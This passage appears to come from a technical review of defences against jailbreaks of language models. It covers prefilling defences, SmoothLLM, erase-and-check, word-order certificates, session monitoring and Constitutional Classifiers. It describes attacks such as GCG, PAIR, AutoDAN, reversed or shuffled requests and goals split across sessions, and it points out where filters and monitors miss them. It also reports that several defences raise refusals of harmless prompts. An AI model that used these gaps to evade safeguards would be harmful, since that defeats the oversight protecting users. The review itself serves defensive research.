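| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

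Protection extends somewhat past the training depth. A model that practised on openings of up to 25 tokens was about half as vulnerable at 160 tokens as one without recovery training. With practice on only 5 tokens, the model lost most of the benefit by 40 tokens. The model therefore seems to learn partly to recognise harmful text and partly to refuse near a certain position in the text. Co-author Prateek Mittal said deeper alignment was necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences, according to Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

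Later researchers tried to deepen alignment without recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* trained models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers in stages. The total suppression of unsafe tokens over the answer was about three times as strong as with the usual single-stage version. The models also resisted prefilling better.

Bach and colleagues wanted a permanent version of their method of lowering the scores of tokens that the base model favours, because doing this during writing requires running the base model alongside the safety-trained one. They trained a new model to imitate a "teacher" whose score for each token is

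1.2 × (score from the safety-trained model) − 0.2 × (score from the base model),

which exaggerates whatever safety training changed. They report reductions of 48% to 98% in attack success across Llama and Qwen models. The method also adds a penalty on the squared scores of the tokens that the base model favours most. This part is odd, since squaring pushes a score towards zero, which makes a token with a negative score more likely rather than less. The imitation may therefore account for more of the improvement than the penalty does.

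### Training a model to refuse in mid-sentence

Kim and colleagues tried something similar against unfinished prompts, where models tend to complete the sentence before they refuse. Their *abrupt-refusal tuning* taught models to refuse at once, even if the result was ungrammatical. They used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Training Llama 3 to resist prompts with unfinished endings mostly failed. The training prompts used three of the nine types of unfinished ending. Of these three, the model improved much only on endings that announce a method, where fewer attacks succeeded and refusals came earlier. Of the six types left out of training, it clearly improved only on endings that announce a numbered step, and it became more vulnerable to most of the others. Attack success fell more on complete questions than on unfinished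 ones, although the training targeted the latter.

Kim and colleagues think the model learned to react to distinctive phrases. A phrase like "for example" is a poor warning sign because it appears in so many harmless texts. This could also explain why Qi and colleagues' recovery training did better, since its random cut-off points gave the model no fixed phrase to rely on. But the two trials differ in too many other ways to be sure. For instance, Qi and colleagues tested prefilling with texts much like those in training, whereas Kim and colleagues tested types of ending that the model hadn't practised on.

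On Qwen3-4B, the tuning made refusals come sooner, but it also made attacks succeed more often and reduced the quality of the text. This model usually responds to a harmful prompt by reinterpreting it in a safe way. Kim and colleagues suggest that training it to use stock refusals interfered with this.

### Protecting the first tokens

In their other remedy, Qi and colleagues leave shallow alignment as it is and try to stop later training from removing it. When a company lets customers retrain a model on their own data, a customer can undo the safety training with a hundred harmful examples.

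Write p for the probability that the model being retrained gives to the correct token at position t, and p₀ for the probability that the original model gave it. The new loss adds up, over all positions,

−(2/βₜ) × ln σ(βₜ × ln(p/p₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

It is easier to understand from its gradient, which is the ordinary training gradient multiplied by

wₜ = 2σ(−βₜ × ln(p/p₀)).

At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the customer's data makes a token more probable, the weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster when βₜ is large. Qi and colleagues set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as it was at the start, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at positions two to five, and 0.89 after that. The customer can therefore hardly change how an answer begins, though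 they can change the later text almost freely.

After retraining on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 88.9% of test requests with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the new one. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. Harmless retraining also weakened safety less with the new loss. After training on dialogue summaries, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were nearly as good. The main drawback was in mathematics, where Llama's accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

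Using the same βₜ for every token worked less well, which supports the focus on early tokens. With βₜ at 0.1, the harmful examples still raised the attack success rate to 86.2%. With βₜ at 2, the model stayed safe but learned harmless tasks less well, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 25.5% before the retraining to 2.1%.

The results also depend on increasing the size of the training steps gradually. Qi and colleagues did this over the first ten steps because the weight starts at 1, so the first few steps can do damage before the protection takes effect. Without the gradual increase, an attack that trains the model to call itself absolutely obedient succeeded 69.6% of the time instead of 8.1%. With the gradual increase but the ordinary loss, the rate was 44.8%, so the gradual increase and the modified loss both seem necessary.

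This loss can protect a model only if its owner controls the retraining, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use any loss they like. It also doesn't defend against prefilling, since the model's refusals still depend on the first few tokens of its response.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

*Any-Depth Alignment* builds on the finding that a model's internal activity reveals a harmful answer more clearly at the tokens that open an assistant message. As the model writes, the method inserts these tokens at intervals into a temporary copy of the text.

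In the *rethinking* version, the model then adds up to 20 more tokens to the copy. If they contain a refusal, the system shows it and stops. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original answer. This version requires no training. The *probe* version reads the model's activity at one inserted token, without generating extra text, and stops the answer if a simple classifier labels the text harmful.

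To test the method far into an answer, the researchers retrained a GPT model to produce harmful texts averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They prefilled other models with up to the first 2,500 tokens of these texts and checked whether each defence reacted. The table shows the range of refusal rates over four sets of requests for Gemma-2-9B with 500 prefilled tokens.

| Defence | Refused or stopped |
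|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (guard model) | 91.0–94.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (guard model) | 95.6–99.6% |
| Probe | 99.7–100% |

The probe stayed near 100% at every length on every open model tested. The paper's text gives a rate of about 40% for recovery training at 500 tokens, lower than any figure for Gemma in the table. This may be an average that includes Llama 2, the other model with this training. Either way, recovery training was less effective at lengths well beyond the 100-token range used in training, as the experiment with different training depths would suggest.

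Rethinking also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, which refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens without rethinking, but more than 95% of the time with it, even after 500 tokens. Rethinking was less successful on a distilled DeepSeek model, although the probe remained near 100%, so that model's activity contained a signal of harm that did not reliably lead to a refusal.

The comparison with recovery training is somewhat unfair, because the two defences had different tasks. A recovery-trained model had to write a recognisable refusal phrase within 50 tokens, and an answer that trailed off into harmless text counted as a failure. The probe only had to classify 500 tokens of openly harmful text. Both guard models could do that too. Much of the gap between the two defences therefore comes from checking the answer at all, rather than from any special property of the inserted tokens.

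The paper describes its tests as different from the probe's training data, but the two may overlap because, according to an appendix, the harmful training texts and the test texts came from the same kind of retrained GPT model. The probe could therefore have learned that model's style as well as harmfulness.

The tests with adversarial prompts are better evidence here, because Gemma and Llama wrote those answers themselves. The researchers used four attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and checked the answers every 25 tokens. The probe cut the attacks' average success rate on Gemma from above 50% to 2%. Recovery training helped little against the attacks that reword the request. One of these, AutoDAN, succeeded on Gemma 94% of the time with recovery training and 92% without it.

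Later retraining weakened recovery training far more than it weakened the probe. After 50 steps of retraining on harmless data, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate with 100 prefilled tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still caught more than 99% after 1,000 steps. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made models more resistant to harmless retraining, but they measured answers to plain requests. Retraining thus seems to remove the ability to switch to a refusal mid-answer well before the ability to refuse at the start.

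### Combining a classifier with a second model

Fang and colleagues use recovery training as one part of a larger system, SafeThinker. A small classifier attached to the model sorts each request as harmful, harmless or uncertain. Harmful requests get a fixed refusal. Requests that look harmless go to a "twin" of the model, trained with Qi and colleagues' recipe. For uncertain requests, the original model and the twin write the answer together. The system compares their predictions at each token and averages them if they are similar. If they differ sharply, it takes the twin's most likely token, on the assumption that an attack has corrupted the original model's prediction.

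On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 70% to 0%, and the rate for DeepInception, a role-playing attack, fell from 84.8% to 0.7%. A collection of older jailbreaks still succeeded in 9.4% of cases, down from 43.2%. Scores for conversation, mathematics and database queries changed little.

The results for parts of the system on Llama-3-8B are more informative.

| System | 10 prefilled tokens | 40 prefilled tokens | PAIR | DeepInception |
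|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 68.5% | 9.0% | 23.0% |
| Twin alone | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.6% |
| Joint writing alone | 5.8% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Full system | 3.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Against prefilling, the twin alone did better than the full system. This makes sense because joint writing gives the original model, which is vulnerable to prefilling, some influence over the answer. The full system did better than the twin on disguised requests, but joint writing alone did equally well on them. The classifier often labelled prefilled attacks harmless, so Fang and colleagues send apparently harmless requests to the twin. The classifier's main benefit may be that it avoids running two models on every request.

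### Deciding before answering

Recovery training is meant to stop a model's safety from depending on the first tokens it writes. *ShallowDefend* instead puts the safety decision at the start of the output. At every turn of a conversation, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply.

The researchers trained this with reinforcement learning on conversations, half of them harmless and half built around harmful requests with five multi-turn attacks. Because they knew which kind each conversation was, they could reward the model without a judge. The model earned 1 if its decision at the last turn was correct and a reply followed, and 0 otherwise. If no reply were required, a model could earn the reward by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing. Another version, in which a judge scored the reply, also let the model redirect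 the user to something safe.

The table shows results for the version without a judge. "Format only" means that the model was instructed to assess and decide but had no further training. The average covers five multi-turn benchmarks, one of which consists of attacks by people. XSB, like XSTest, contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Safe answers, average | Safe answers, human attacks | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
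|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Format only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% | 33.8% |
| Trained | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Format only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Trained | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

These are the best average safety scores in the paper apart from the judge-based version on Llama, which reached 92.9%. On Qwen, the format alone produced more than half of the improvement. Human attackers still did much better than the automated attacks, obtaining unsafe answers in 41.5% of cases on the trained Llama model and 24.8% on Qwen.

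Both trained models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, and Qwen's refusals on XSTest more than tripled, so the paper seems too generous in calling the loss of helpfulness modest. The harmless training conversations presumably included few requests that sound dangerous, so the models had little practice telling these from harmful ones. Some rival methods have the same problem. Llama trained with X-Boundary, the strongest rival on that model, refused 50.3% of the XSB prompts and averaged 86.3% for safety.

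To test whether the stated decision controls the reply, the researchers forced the model to decide to refuse. Every reply was then safe, even before training. This shows that the decision can influence the reply, but it isn't surprising, since Qi and colleagues had already made base models much safer by prefilling an apology. The paper also reports that training on only the tokens up to the decision was enough to change the replies. However, the same weights produce both the decision and the reply, so training on the decision can change the reply directly.

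A more revealing test would force a decision to comply in harmful conversations. If the replies became harmful, this would show that the decision controls the reply whether it is to comply or to refuse. But it would also mean that an attacker who can prefill the model's output could write the decision for it. Multi-turn attackers who can type only their own messages can't do this, and they are the attackers the defence was designed to stop.

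### Coverage, costs and adaptive attackers

The trials test different attacks, mostly on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their success rates don't give a ranking.

| Method | Models | Main attacks tested | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | Llama 2, later Gemma 2 | Prefilling, adversarial strings, resampling, code | None |
| Protected first tokens | Llama 2, Gemma | Harmful retraining | None |
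| Abrupt-refusal tuning | Llama 3, Qwen3 | Unfinished prompts | None |
| *Any-Depth Alignment* | Six open model families, Claude Sonnet 4 | Prefilling, adversarial prompts, retraining | Regular checks |
| SafeThinker | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Prefilling, disguised prompts | A classifier, sometimes a second model |
| *ShallowDefend* | Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | Multi-turn attacks | An assessment at every turn |

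None of the main tests used reversed or shuffled requests. The closest attack tested hides a request in code, and it still succeeded more than 50% of the time after recovery training. HARC, which trains the model's signals of harmfulness and refusal, also made the least progress against an attack of that kind.

Figures for refusals of harmless requests are hard to compare because studies count them differently. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports a rate of 0.4% on XSTest for the probe on Gemma and 14.0% for the model without any defence. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only answers that the probe flagged, and a user would still get the model's own refusals as well. The paper also criticises recovery training for raising the rate of such refusals. The criticism seems to apply to Llama 2, but Gemma's rate with recovery training was 12.8%, slightly lower than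 without any defence. Llama Guard 4 had few false alarms on XSTest (1.3%) but flagged 13.2% of answers to a general knowledge test, compared with 0.3% for the probe.

Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, because it reuses the model's earlier computations. A guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. With a check every 25 tokens, the probe adds about one second to a 1,000-token answer if the checks run one after another. Rethinking takes more computation, because at the same interval it can write 20 extra tokens for every 25 in the answer.

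All these methods have had little testing against attackers who adapt to them. Qi and colleagues ran a new GCG search against the recovery-trained model, which is better than reusing old strings. But the search targeted only a compliant opening, and this model can start to comply and then refuse. A search that targeted a longer stretch of the answer would be a harder test, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks may succeed. None of the three kinds of attack in *Any-Depth Alignment* is designed to keep the probe's score low.

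How well a defence against prefilling works also depends on who controls the model. People who run an open-weight model can switch off the probe or SafeThinker's classifier as easily as they can prefill an answer. They would have to retrain the model to remove recovery training, which is stored in the weights, but the Gemma result suggests that 50 steps on harmless data may be enough.

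## Input filters and mathematical guarantees

An input filter reads the prompt before the model does and needs no access to the model's weights. Some filters have a proof that certain changes to a prompt can't get past them. Whether such a proof helps against reordering depends on which changes it covers.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter measures how improbable a language model finds a prompt, and blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues, and separately Alon and Kamfonas, studied such filters in 2023 as a defence against GCG, whose strings look like gibberish. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate to nearly zero, but reduced the success of PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary prose, by only 32%. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues,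 2023) points out that AutoDAN gets past these filters by searching for natural-looking text.

Shuffled words should also have high perplexity, because each word is unlikely to follow the one before it. But in *FlipAttack*, harmful requests disguised in Base64 had a far lower average perplexity than harmless prompts with random characters added, so a perplexity filter could block the harmless prompts and let the harmful ones through.

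Because perplexity is an average over tokens, a strange passage can go unnoticed in a long prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each ordinary token has a probability of 1 in 30 and each token of an adversarial string has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Twenty adversarial tokens after a ten-token request give a perplexity of about 1,440. After 980 ordinary tokens, the same twenty give a perplexity of about 34, compared with 30 for ordinary text alone. Scoring short stretches separately would avoid this but create more chances for a false alarm.

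False alarms are likely because the filter flags unusual text whether or not it is hostile. Computer code, a message full of typing errors or a question in a language that is rare in the scoring model's training data may all be scored as improbable. A threshold low enough to catch mild shuffling will probably block some of these too. Even a small error rate matters when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million prompts are attacks, and a filter catches all of them but also blocks 1% of the rest, about 99% of the prompts it blocks are harmless.

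### Geometry instead of probability

In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for adversarial prompts without using next-token probabilities. They train a small neural network to tell which of several collections of harmless prompts a text comes from. They then take two measurements from the vectors (lists of numbers) the network computes.

One concerns the whole prompt. If μ is the average distance to the k nearest prompts and w is the distance to the furthest of those k, the score is

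k × μ / (w − μ).

Leaving aside the constant k, neighbours spread evenly along a line give a score of 1, and neighbours spread evenly over a disc give 2. Yung and colleagues expect adversarial prompts to score higher because they fall in unusual, more complex regions. The other measurement concerns each pair of consecutive words. For their vectors u and v, it is

(angle between u and v) / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖),

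which is large where the text turns sharply from one meaning to another. A classifier trained on labelled examples combines the two measurements. Yung and colleagues report that it detects about 99% of adversarial prompts and takes a quarter of an hour of GPU time to train.

The second measurement compares neighbouring words, so it should react to reordering. However, the formula gives the same value whichever word's vector comes first, and reversing a whole sentence keeps every pair of neighbours together. An exact reversal therefore changes the total only by changing the vectors themselves, which happens because the network mixes each word with the words around it. A random shuffle should be easier to detect because it breaks up the pairs.

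To test a detector on reordered jailbreaks, researchers would also have to check that the reordered prompts still work. Shuffling can disable a jailbreak, especially an adversarial string, and a detector that flags disabled prompts may still miss working ones.

### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM uses this fragility as a defence. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes a random q percent of the characters in each, and sends all the copies to the model. A judge then labels each answer as jailbroken or not. If more than half are jailbroken, the user receives one of those answers. Otherwise, the user receives one of the others. One type of change, the "swap", replaces characters with random ones rather than exchanging their places. The words stay in order, so "The museum opens at nine" might become "The mus#um opexs at nine".

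Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. PAIR's success rate fell by 60% on average across four models, more than with the perplexity filter. Robey and colleagues also optimised attack strings against a version of the defence that GCG can handle. These strings worked no better than ordinary ones, though a search against the real defence might find stronger ones.

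The results for two copies are odd. With 10% of characters swapped, GCG still succeeded in 13.9% of cases on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2, yet the paper reports that altering 10% of a string's characters once can bring the success rate below 1%. Two copies should do no worse than one, because both answers must be jailbroken for the attack to win the vote. The judge may be responsible. SmoothLLM alters the request as well as the string, and Robey and colleagues noticed that models often replied to heavily altered prompts by saying that the question made no sense, which some judges count as a jailbreak.

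Altering every prompt also hurts ordinary use. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, accuracy on questions about everyday physical situations fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna. Robey and colleagues propose to avoid this by returning the answer to the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As described, that rule would undo the defence, because if the altered copies of an attack lead to refusals, the vote finds no jailbreak and the user receives the answer to the original, working attack. The paper reports that the variant is about as robust as the standard method, so the description probably leaves out a step.

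The mathematical guarantee rests on an assumption about the string. Robey and colleagues call a string *k-unstable* if it fails whenever at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. Let α be the chance that a random copy changes at least k of them. The defence then succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N (for even N),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4%. In their Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of which fall in the string.

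A reversed request has no separate string for the noise to break. The altered copies keep the attacker's word order, so a model that can read through a few typing errors receives the same disguised request N times. The noise might still help against requests with reversed letters, which many models can barely decode, but only by making the request unreadable.

*Semantic smoothing* seems better suited to reordered text, because it rewrites copies of the prompt while keeping their meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that the method balanced safety and ordinary performance better than the other defences it compared, on three models and three attacks. If a rewrite put scrambled words back in order, the model could refuse the request as it normally would. But the rewrite could also recover the wrong request, as GPT-4 did in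 one of the *FlipAttack* tests.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because SmoothLLM was tested on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yung and colleagues observe that its effectiveness depends on how much it alters the prompt and how well the underlying model refuses. A newer model could therefore give quite different results.

### Checking shortened versions

*Erase-and-check*, a method from Kumar and colleagues, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the adversarial string being fragile. It needs a safety filter that labels text harmful or harmless. To defend against strings added at the end of a prompt, it checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to d tokens removed. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method blocks the prompt.

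Suppose a bookshop's filter flags the request "How does the novel end", and a customer adds "violet seven gate". Removing the last three words produces the original request, which the filter flags. The same argument works for any addition of up to d tokens, whatever they are and however the attacker found them. For every added string s of that length,

share of prompts flagged with s added ≥ share of plain requests flagged.

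The guaranteed detection rate is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. It was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, a much smaller language model trained as a classifier. DistilBERT was tested on 120 requests from AdvBench, and its training set included 400 others. Since AdvBench has many near-duplicates, accuracy on unfamiliar requests could be lower.

Blocking a prompt when any single check flags it gives a stronger guarantee than requiring a majority of checks to flag it. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority rule could cover added strings of at most d/2 tokens. But each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. With up to 30 tokens removed from the end, the Llama 2 filter still labelled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly, and the DistilBERT filter at least 98%. These prompts, written by ChatGPT, include questions about solar energy and Halloween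 traditions, so they are much easier to tell from harmful requests than harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

To cover tokens scattered anywhere in a prompt, the method has to remove each combination of up to d tokens in turn. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with at most six tokens removed. With DistilBERT, the average time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. Covering a single block of up to 30 tokens took only 0.30 seconds.

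Kumar and colleagues also tried faster variants of their method that give no guarantee. On its own, DistilBERT missed every harmful request that carried a 20-token GCG string made to fool it. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions of each prompt raised detection above 90%. A random 30% includes the exact original request only 30% of the time, so the filter must also flag many versions that are missing some of the request or still contain a little of the GCG string.

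### Why reordering falls outside the guarantee

Removing tokens never changes the order of those that remain. If the customer instead writes "end novel the does How", the shortened versions include "end novel the does" and "end novel", but no deletions can put "How" before "end". The original request is not among the texts the filter checks, so the proof doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself to future work.

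Whether the filter still recognises the scrambled text depends on its own ability. The Llama 2 filter is poorly suited to this because it is instructed to answer "not harmful" when a request is unclear. That instruction reduces false alarms on fragments of harmless prompts, but it probably also lets scrambled requests through. Trained guard models also missed nearly all the reversed requests in *FlipAttack*.

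Checking every order of the prompt's words would restore the guarantee, but 14 different words have about 87 billion orders. It would also block any harmless sentence whose words could be rearranged into a harmful one. Checking a short list of known disguises is much more practical. If the method also checked the prompt with its words reversed and with its letters reversed, the texts checked would again include the original request when an attacker had used either reversal. This requires two extra checks but covers only those two disguises, so an attacker could use another arrangement.

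### A certificate for word order

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) certifies classifiers against reordering. These classifiers assign a text to one of a few classes, such as the topic of a news story. The method uses *randomised smoothing*, which also inspired SmoothLLM. It classifies many randomly shuffled copies of a text and returns the most common label.

The measure of a reordering is its total displacement, the sum of the distances that the words move. For the reversed five-word request, this is 12.

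| Word | How | does | the | novel | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| New position | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The *certified radius* is the largest total displacement for which the proof says that the label will stay the same:

radius = λ × (p₁ − p₂),

where λ sets the amount of shuffling and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels among the shuffled copies. The proof shows that moving one word by one place changes the probability of any label by at most 1/(2λ). A total displacement of D can therefore lower p₁ by D/(2λ) and raise p₂ by the same amount. The gap closes by at most D/λ, and the leading label stays in front as long as D is less than λ times the gap.

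With λ = 5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 4. Exchanging two neighbouring words gives a displacement of 2, which is within the radius, but reversing all five words gives 12, which is far outside it. With the same p₁ and p₂, covering the reversal would take a λ of more than 15, three times the length of the sentence. The mismatch grows with length, because reversing n words gives a displacement of about n²/2, while the radius can't exceed λ. For a film review of 215 words, the average in one of the test sets, reversal gives a displacement of 23,112.

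The proof doesn't cover displacements outside the radius, though the label may still stay the same. When the method shuffles the whole text, the formula greatly understates the protection. Every starting order then leads to the same distribution of shuffled copies, so reordering can't affect the result, a fact that Zhang and colleagues use in another of their proofs. The drawback is that the classifier ignores order completely and must give "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" the same label.

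That loss mattered little for the tasks tested, because a review's vocabulary usually shows whether it is positive. Certified accuracy was between 83.4% and 95.6% across three sets of texts, two types of classifier and three levels of shuffling. This is the share of texts that the method labels correctly with some certified radius, however small, and it falls as the required radius grows. Word order may matter more for judging harmfulness than for judging film reviews, since the same words can describe preventing something or causing it.

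The proof also differs from the procedure, because it treats the noise as an independent random shift for each word, while in a real shuffle two words can't land in the same place. In addition, the paper uses λ both for the length of a group of shuffled words and for half that length. The radius given by the formula is therefore less exact than it looks, except when the method shuffles the whole text.

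### From a label to a written answer

A certificate of this kind guarantees that a classifier will keep choosing the same label from a short list. A chat model writes free text instead, so moving two words in a prompt could leave the first paragraph of its answer intact but change a sentence in the fifth. Zhang and colleagues' proof does not limit such changes.

One could reduce each answer to two labels, jailbroken or not, as SmoothLLM does. The guarantee would then apply to the majority label, which could be wrong if the judge mislabelled answers. It would also cover only the label's stability, so if a model usually complied with the shuffled copies of a harmful request, small reorderings of that request would be guaranteed to lead to the same unsafe result.

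Shuffling the copies could even make a chat model less safe. Zhang and colleagues train their classifiers on shuffled text, whereas most of a chat model's safety training presumably uses ordinary sentences. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, a single random shuffle of words and images roughly doubled the attack success rate on GPT-4o, so a defence that shuffled every prompt would do the shuffling for the attacker. The defence would also take a great deal of computation, because Zhang and colleagues classify 100,000 noisy copies of each text to estimate its radius with 99.9% confidence, and a chat model would have to write an answer to every copy.

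A certified classifier could instead decide which prompts reach the chat model. The certificate would then cover only the decision to block a prompt. If the classifier misses a harmful request in its normal order, the certificate offers no protection against that request in any order. It also does not cover an answer the attacker has prefilled, or a request spread over several messages that the classifier reads one at a time.

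## Evidence from safeguards around deployed models

Besides filtering single prompts, a company that runs a model for its users can examine both sides of every conversation, stop an answer halfway, and decide which kinds of input its interface accepts. How much this helps against rearranged text depends first on how much of the text a safeguard checks at once.

### One message, one conversation or several

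*Turn-level* monitoring, as *SoK* defines it, covers the current message or reply. *Session-level* monitoring covers one whole conversation, and *cross-session* monitoring links several.

If a customer writes "end novel the does How" to a bookshop chatbot that refuses to give away endings, the whole request is in one message, so a monitor that checks one turn at a time can detect it if it can read scrambled words. If the customer works up to the last chapter over nine questions, the monitor may need to see the whole conversation. A customer could also ask in three separate conversations who had a key, who had an alibi and who inherits the house, then work out the culprit from the answers, even though the chatbot did not give away the ending in any of them.

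*SoK* lists the narrowest scope of monitoring that would expose each of 45 published attacks. By its count, six need only turn-level monitoring, 28 need monitoring of the whole session, and 11 need monitoring across several linked sessions. The researchers based these judgements on reading the papers and did not run any monitors.

One of the six turn-level attacks was used in the experiment on rising, repeated and random levels of malice. The order of the questions strongly affected whether some models complied, but each conversation ended with an explicit harmful request that a monitor could flag without reading the rest. Reordering can therefore weaken a model's refusal without hiding the harmful request from a monitor.

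Eight of the 11 cross-session attacks try several versions of a conversation and use the results of one to steer the others. Linking these attempts could expose the search early, but it may not be essential, because the successful version still pursues the whole harmful goal and ends in a harmful answer that a session-level monitor can read. The other three attacks split the goal between sessions, so linking seems necessary to detect them. *SoK* analyses both kinds without testing them, so it gives no evidence of how well linking would work.

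### The price of wider monitoring

Wider monitoring takes more computation. After ten messages of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole conversation each time has processed 55 messages' worth of text, although storing earlier computations avoids most of the repetition. Linking sessions is harder because a million conversations form about 500 billion pairs, so a provider has to choose which ones to compare. Comparing only conversations from the same account can miss an attacker who opens several accounts.

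Linking conversations also reduces users' privacy. The provider has to store them and connect them to a person, and nearly all of the people affected will have done nothing wrong. Someone who asks about a medical symptom in one conversation and a dispute with an employer in another may have good reason not to want the two read together.

*SoK* recommends that evaluations of cross-session monitoring state how the monitor links conversations and what this costs. It also points out that a monitor can update its estimate of the risk after every turn instead of waiting for the conversation to end. Tests of such a monitor should measure how early it intervenes and how stable its decisions are, as well as whether it is eventually right.

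### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, guarded Anthropic's model with two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer and estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. Both classifiers are language models trained mainly on examples that another model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The researchers also translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.

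The system can't take back a decision to stop, so a single false alarm ends a harmless answer. Training therefore has to take account of the highest estimate so far. If pᵢ is the estimate at token i, the score at token t is

max(p₁, …, pₜ).

Training on this maximum alone can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. Sharma and colleagues therefore started training on the separate estimates and gradually shifted to the maximum.

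They first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, of whom about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. The ten test questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which would make it unusable as a product.

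To compare the layers of protection, the researchers reran a sample of the testers' prompts. The attack success rate was about 14% with the model's own safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% rate is low for jailbreak attempts, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The same methods with rules for all four kinds of weapon gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, so the small increase in refusals is partly due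 to the narrower subject.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a guarded model. According to its web page on the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

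The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them and investigate accounts that often trigger them. Investigating such accounts would be a limited kind of cross-session monitoring that intrudes on fewer people than linking everyone's conversations. But it would probably miss requests split between sessions, because each part looks harmless and may never trigger a classifier.

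Willison (2025) objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because a method that works on only some of the questions also exposes a concerning gap. Sharma and colleagues justify the focus by arguing that a non-expert needs reliable help with many steps of a complex process. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent, because a method that works on one question may well work on similar ones. An attacker who needs help with only one step would also still have a 60% chance of getting it.

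### Judging the answer together with the prompt

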